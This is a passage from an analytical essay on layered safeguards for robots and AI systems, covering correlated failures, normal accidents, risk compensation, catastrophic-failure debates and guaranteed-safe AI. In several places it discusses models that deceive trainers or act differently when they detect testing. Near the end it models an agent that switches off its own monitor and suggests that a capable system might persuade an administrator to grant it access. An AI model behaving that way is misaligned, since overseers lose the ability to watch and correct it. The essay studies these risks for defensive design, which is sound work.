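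Kim and colleagues argue for separate safeguards partly because engineers can inspect and replace them one at a time. Adding a rule about chemicals, for example, should not require retraining the robot's planner. The opposing view is that developers should build safety into the model through training. Kim and colleagues reply that even a well-trained model will sometimes fail to recognise a hazard, and the robot will then carry out the model's decision unless a separate safeguard blocks it.

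To be truly separate, they write, the safeguard should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible. They admit that this is hard when the safeguard is itself a large pretrained model, because models from different companies may share data and design choices. The measured overlap in language models' errors supports that concern. The difficulty matters most for hazards that nobody listed, because only a large pretrained model is likely to recognise them, and such a model is also the kind of safeguard most likely to miss what the planner misses. A gas sensor or a simple rule would be more independent, but someone has to anticipate the hazard to add one.

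### Building the AI itself from bounded parts

Two proposals from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, apply the same idea inside the generator. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler notes that advanced AI is often pictured as a single agent that has its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans. He proposes separating these roles. To build a factory, for instance, people would describe the goal to several generative models, which would produce many different plans. Other models would criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Separate agents would then each carry out a limited part of the chosen plan, with a schedule and a budget, while further models monitored the results.

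Drexler allows arbitrarily capable models in any of the roles, so the protection has to come from how the roles fit together. A bad plan does no harm if the critics reject it, and a model that makes plans can't carry them out. Plans also have to be explicit, because another part of the system must be able to follow them.

A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objects that a developer could also give a single agent a budget, and that a written plan can still be deceptive. The commenter would also examine the model's internal activity while it writes the plan. Another reader of Drexler's post points out that a collection of mostly well-behaved parts may still have bad incentives as a whole, such as constant pressure for a larger budget. Drexler's design relies on critics that don't make the same mistakes as the planners. If they do, dividing the roles adds overhead but little safety.

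*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, sets out a more demanding plan that would limit what the parts can do as well as how they fit together. Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works although nobody understands why, which includes most of modern machine learning. Developers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where they used it. The finished system would reason in roughly human ways and stay within roughly human abilities. For example, a chess program of this kind would be good at chess for the same reasons a good human player is.

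If cognitive emulation worked, its systems would fail in the ways people do, so designers could make up for the missing data by drawing on long experience of human failure before the first accident. Laws, audits and working practices already allow for such failures. But Conjecture published few technical details, called its route slower than the usual one and said that it would not prevent deliberate misuse. Its own comparison with chess illustrates the drawbacks. Deep Blue, the older program, needed a great deal of specialised human work and was still far weaker than AlphaZero, which learned by playing. Engineers can already build systems along Drexler's lines from existing models, but cognitive emulation depends on a method that Conjecture has not shown.

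### Layers that fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use a calculation to show how much the benefit of layering safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. In their example, a developer has ten safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if the failures always coincide, which is no better than using one technique.

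Dung and Mai then check seven techniques for making AI models safe against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap and fit easily into current practice: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI's ratings, or under the supervision of a weaker model. By their reasoning, the last two are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and training on people's ratings is vulnerable to five of those six. The shared conditions include a sudden jump in the model's abilities and a model that learns early on to deceive its trainers. A developer who uses all three techniques should not count them as three separate layers.

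Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only condition Dung and Mai find that clearly threatens both is that a model may carry its safety training over to new situations in a dangerous way. Nobody knows yet whether the two techniques work well together.

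These are tentative judgements based on reasoning, not experiment. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which they call promising because they are so different. Their paper therefore provides no evidence that a speed limit in a motor controller will fail whenever the model does. It does give designers a reason to prefer a safeguard that fails in different cases over one that fails less often. Suppose the main safeguard fails in 10% of cases. One addition fails in only 5%, but always when the main safeguard also fails, so the pair fails in 5%. A cruder addition fails in 20% of cases, but independently of the main safeguard, so that pair fails in only 2%.

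Without failure data, designers can only look for shared causes of failure, such as a camera or map that several layers use. This helps them choose between designs but doesn't justify multiplying the layers' failure rates as if the layers failed independently.

### Accidents in which every part works

Even independent safeguards can cause harm by affecting one another. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and one problem leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices can make this worse. In October 1966, a metal plate that designers had added late as a safety measure came loose in the Fermi reactor near Detroit. It blocked coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

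The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Four parts form 6 pairs and eight form 28, not counting larger groups. Kim and colleagues describe a mild problem of this kind, in which each safeguard applies its own strictest rule and together they stop the robot unnecessarily.

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, makes a related criticism in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She points out that accidents also happen when nothing has failed, although engineers often picture an accident as a chain of failures that a safeguard can break at any link. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way in December 1999, with its landing legs, sensors and software all behaving as specified. The legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors picked up the jolt, and the software registered it as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the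 ground.

Something similar could happen in the warehouse. Suppose a worker comes near while the arm is carrying the leaking bottle over bin A. The gate slows the arm, a progress monitor raises an alarm because the job is taking too long, and the fallback holds the arm still, so the bottle drips into the limescale remover. All three parts worked correctly, so making any of them more accurate would not have prevented this.

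Leveson doesn't conclude that safeguards are useless. She treats safety as a matter of control and offers a method, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, that needs no failure data. Analysts take each command in the system and ask how it could cause harm in a particular situation. For the halt command, they might write:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the warehouse arm |
|---|---|
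| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | The arm keeps moving towards a worker |
| Somebody gives it when it causes harm | The arm stops with the bottle above bin A |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The power goes off before the gripper has locked |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The arm restarts while a worker is still wiping the belt |

The analysis would probably have exposed the problem above bin A before the first run, but it still depends on people knowing that the bottle contains bleach and the bin contains acid.

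Designers can also limit the interactions. A safeguard that can only cut power to the arm interacts with the rest of the system in fewer ways than one that can also steer the arm. Perrow's accidents are hard to stop because they happen fast, but a slow machine gives people time to notice a problem and step in. His argument counts against adding safeguards carelessly, and it is strongest for machines that must be both fast and complicated.

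### Safeguards that lead people to take more risk

People may cancel out the benefit of a safeguard by behaving less carefully, which researchers call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that extra pedestrian deaths had offset the lives saved inside cars. In a later study of Munich taxis, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as those without. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths in the United States, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive worse.

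One plausible explanation is that better brakes let a driver go faster, while a seat belt helps only in a crash. A better stop for a robot is like better brakes. If new brakes double a robot arm's deceleration from 2 to 4 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 1 metre per second stops in half the distance. If a manager then raises the speed to 1.41 metres per second, the stopping distance is the same as before. The arm gets more work done, but if it hits somebody at full speed, it does so with twice the energy.

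Other people may also adapt to the system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues suggest in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that drivers might become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. A million safe miles recorded while those drivers were still cautious would then be weak evidence that the cars will be safe later.

The total risk also depends on how many machines people use. According to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026), manufacturers shipped about 2,500 human-shaped robots in 2024, and one forecast for 2026 is around 82,000, or 33 times as many. Even if each 2026 robot did the same amount of work as a 2024 model with a tenth of the accidents, the total number of accidents would more than triple. A safeguard that makes a robot acceptable in more places contributes to this growth, but the growth isn't evidence of risk compensation,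 since cheaper and more useful robots would sell better anyway.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take the argument much further in *AI Safety*. They compare AI development to a climb in which the climber is certain to fall eventually. Equipment that prevents an early fall lets the climber get higher, so the fall does more damage. Similarly, safeguards make the final outcome worse if every AI system will eventually fail, more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and safeguards let systems become more powerful before they fail.

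The conclusion depends on all three premises. A year of safe operation doesn't make the warehouse arm more powerful, and its worst accident stays about the same size. The premise about growing power is more realistic for a general-purpose AI that receives more authority after every success. Even then, people could use the extra time that safeguards provide to reduce the eventual harm, or they could stop increasing the system's authority. An organisation can at least keep its old limits when it installs a new safeguard and require separate evidence before relaxing them.

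### A failure that nobody can rehearse

The bleach accident would be serious, but people would investigate it and change the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the decisive failure of a highly capable AI would leave nobody to do so. Developers can test safeguards only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. With the first system strong enough to overpower it, the safeguards have to work the first time, in a situation that no test has reproduced. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

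Adding more layers doesn't solve the problem of new situations, because every layer faces the new situation at once. A capable system might also behave well during tests because it recognises that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that tests can't easily rule out the possibility that a system is detecting features found only in the test environment.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's abilities from the power people give it. Hospitals, banks and factories adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and a system normally has to succeed at small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. An AI that badly misinterpreted its instructions would therefore fail many times in minor ways first. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar controls, including audits, monitoring,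 limited access and automatic fail-safes. Because nobody can predict and prevent every failure, they also recommend making society more resilient, so that it can absorb failures and recover from them.

Gradual deployment works only if people can survive the early failures and learn something from them about later ones. The two pairs of authors disagree about whether these conditions hold, and their dispute is largely about facts.

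| Question of fact | Yudkowsky and Soares | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Will dangerous power arrive slowly enough for people to adapt? | Probably not | Yes, because organisations adopt AI slowly |
| Will small failures resemble the worst one? | No, a much more capable system will fail in new ways | Largely, so people can learn from them |
| Can people keep control of a system they don't trust? | Not if it is far more capable than they are | Yes, by limiting its access and watching what it does |

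Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned part of a research programme on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of progress has since proved that hypothesis false. This counts against the idea that caution will reliably slow the release of powerful models. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, because access to a model does not by itself give anyone control of a power station.

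The other two questions are harder to test, since today's failures can't show how a far more capable system would fail. The more people expect its failures to differ from today's, the less weight they will give to years of safe operation.

### Requiring a guarantee first

Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to provide a quantified safety guarantee before deploying a system above some level of risk. They argue that tests alone can't provide this guarantee because testers may fail to find the dangerous case. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

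A "guaranteed safe" AI system needs three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model and produces either a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. For the warehouse, the world model would describe where each item goes and what the bins contain, and the specification might limit the chance of releasing a poisonous gas to one in a million per day. The verifier would have to show that the arm's plans stay within that limit.

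The obvious objection is that the safeguards were unreliable because knowledge was missing, and the guarantee requires that same knowledge. If the world model leaves out the reaction between bleach and acid, the verifier can approve the fatal plan even when its proof contains no errors. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely.

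Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must operate in a world predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing, because the AI might make good predictions in a form that no human could check. Their most general answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

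*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, adds that the model must be accurate but need not be complete. For example, it could put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. Engineers who simulated a table-tennis robot represented the soft rubber of its bat with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. In the warehouse, a cautious model could treat every liquid as if it might react with every other. The verifier would then reject any plan that puts two liquids in one bin, even though the model contains no chemistry.

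This answers a good part of the objection. The model can leave out most of the world if its cautious assumptions cover the rest. But somebody still has to realise that mixing liquids calls for caution. A model that covered only weights and speeds would miss this danger, just as the original checker did. Cautious assumptions may also mean that the arm needs many more bins. People are even harder to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could write a cautious but useful model of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would seem to need.

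Guarantees also weaken with time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If the system provably meets its specification according to the model, the chance that it does so in reality for *n* steps is at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

If the probability of failure at each step, ε, is at most one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. One remedy is to guarantee a short period and require a new proof before the system may continue. Another is to monitor the surroundings and switch to a backup controller if they stop matching the model.

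When a safety guarantee depends on a world model, designers have a good reason to monitor whether the model still fits. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", but this is true only of an unconditional guarantee. Systems built around guarantees therefore end up with many of the same parts as systems built around layered safeguards. If nobody can write an adequate model, however, someone who demands a guarantee would keep the system out of use, while someone who relies on layers might allow it to start with limited authority.

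The approach has had little testing on physical machines. ARIA's £59 million programme set out to build a "gatekeeper" from a world model and safety specifications (ARIA, 2025). The agency has since cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, attributes an earlier change of direction to the speed of AI progress and names a provably secure firewall as his leading idea for a first demonstration. ARIA does not blame the changes on any failure of world models, so they are not evidence that the method can't work for robots. But they leave its supporters without a demonstration on robots, which would best answer the critics.

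### A slow arm, and systems that cannot simply stop

Suppose the warehouse arm moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second and carries every item in a closed tray that catches leaks. It can then stop anywhere on its route without causing harm. If its moving parts weigh 20 kilograms, they have about 0.6 joules of kinetic energy at full speed. A one-kilogram bottle dropped from one metre hits the floor with about 16 times as much. This limit on the arm's energy holds whatever makes it move, including causes nobody has imagined.

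Most of the arguments for layered safeguards hold for this arm. The fallback is a brake, which doesn't share the language model's errors. People have time to react, and mistakes leave evidence. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts correctly 99% of the time will still make 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. With this arm, nearly all of those mistakes would end in a harmless stop. The exception is when the tray opens over a bin, because stopping the arm can't retrieve bleach that has already dropped. That step needs its own protection, such as the rule that the arm may release items only into empty bins.

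A two-legged robot helping a patient down a flight of stairs cannot safely cut its power, because both of them would fall. Its fallback has to keep them both upright, so it is hardly simpler than normal operation and relies on many of the same parts. Engineers can still make stopping safer by changing the situation with a handrail, a harness or a lift.

A different weakness arises when a software agent administers the server that runs its monitor, because the agent can switch the monitor off. The calculation at the start assumed a monitor that misses 5% of dangerous cases, and gave a 6.9% chance of harm in each such case. If the agent has already switched the monitor off in 10% of dangerous cases, the monitor gives no alarm in 14.5% of them, and the chance of harm rises to about 16%. Tests on an agent without administrator rights would not reveal this weakness. The clean record also becomes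 unreliable, because a monitor that is switched off reports no problems.

| Premise | Slow arm with closed trays | Two-legged robot on stairs | Agent that controls its monitor's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping is safe at any moment | Yes, until it releases an item | No | Often, but it can't undo completed actions |
| The fallback is simpler than the system | Yes | No | Yes, if someone else can withdraw its access |
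| The system can't affect its monitor | Yes | Yes, if engineers keep them separate | No |
| People can learn from early mistakes | Usually | Yes, but a patient may be hurt | Only if the records survive |

For an ordinary agent, the company can make the missing premise true by moving the monitor and its records to a server that the agent can't reach. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a sufficiently capable system to find another way to reach them, for instance by persuading an administrator to give it access. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the company to notice smaller problems long before it gave such a system that much authority.
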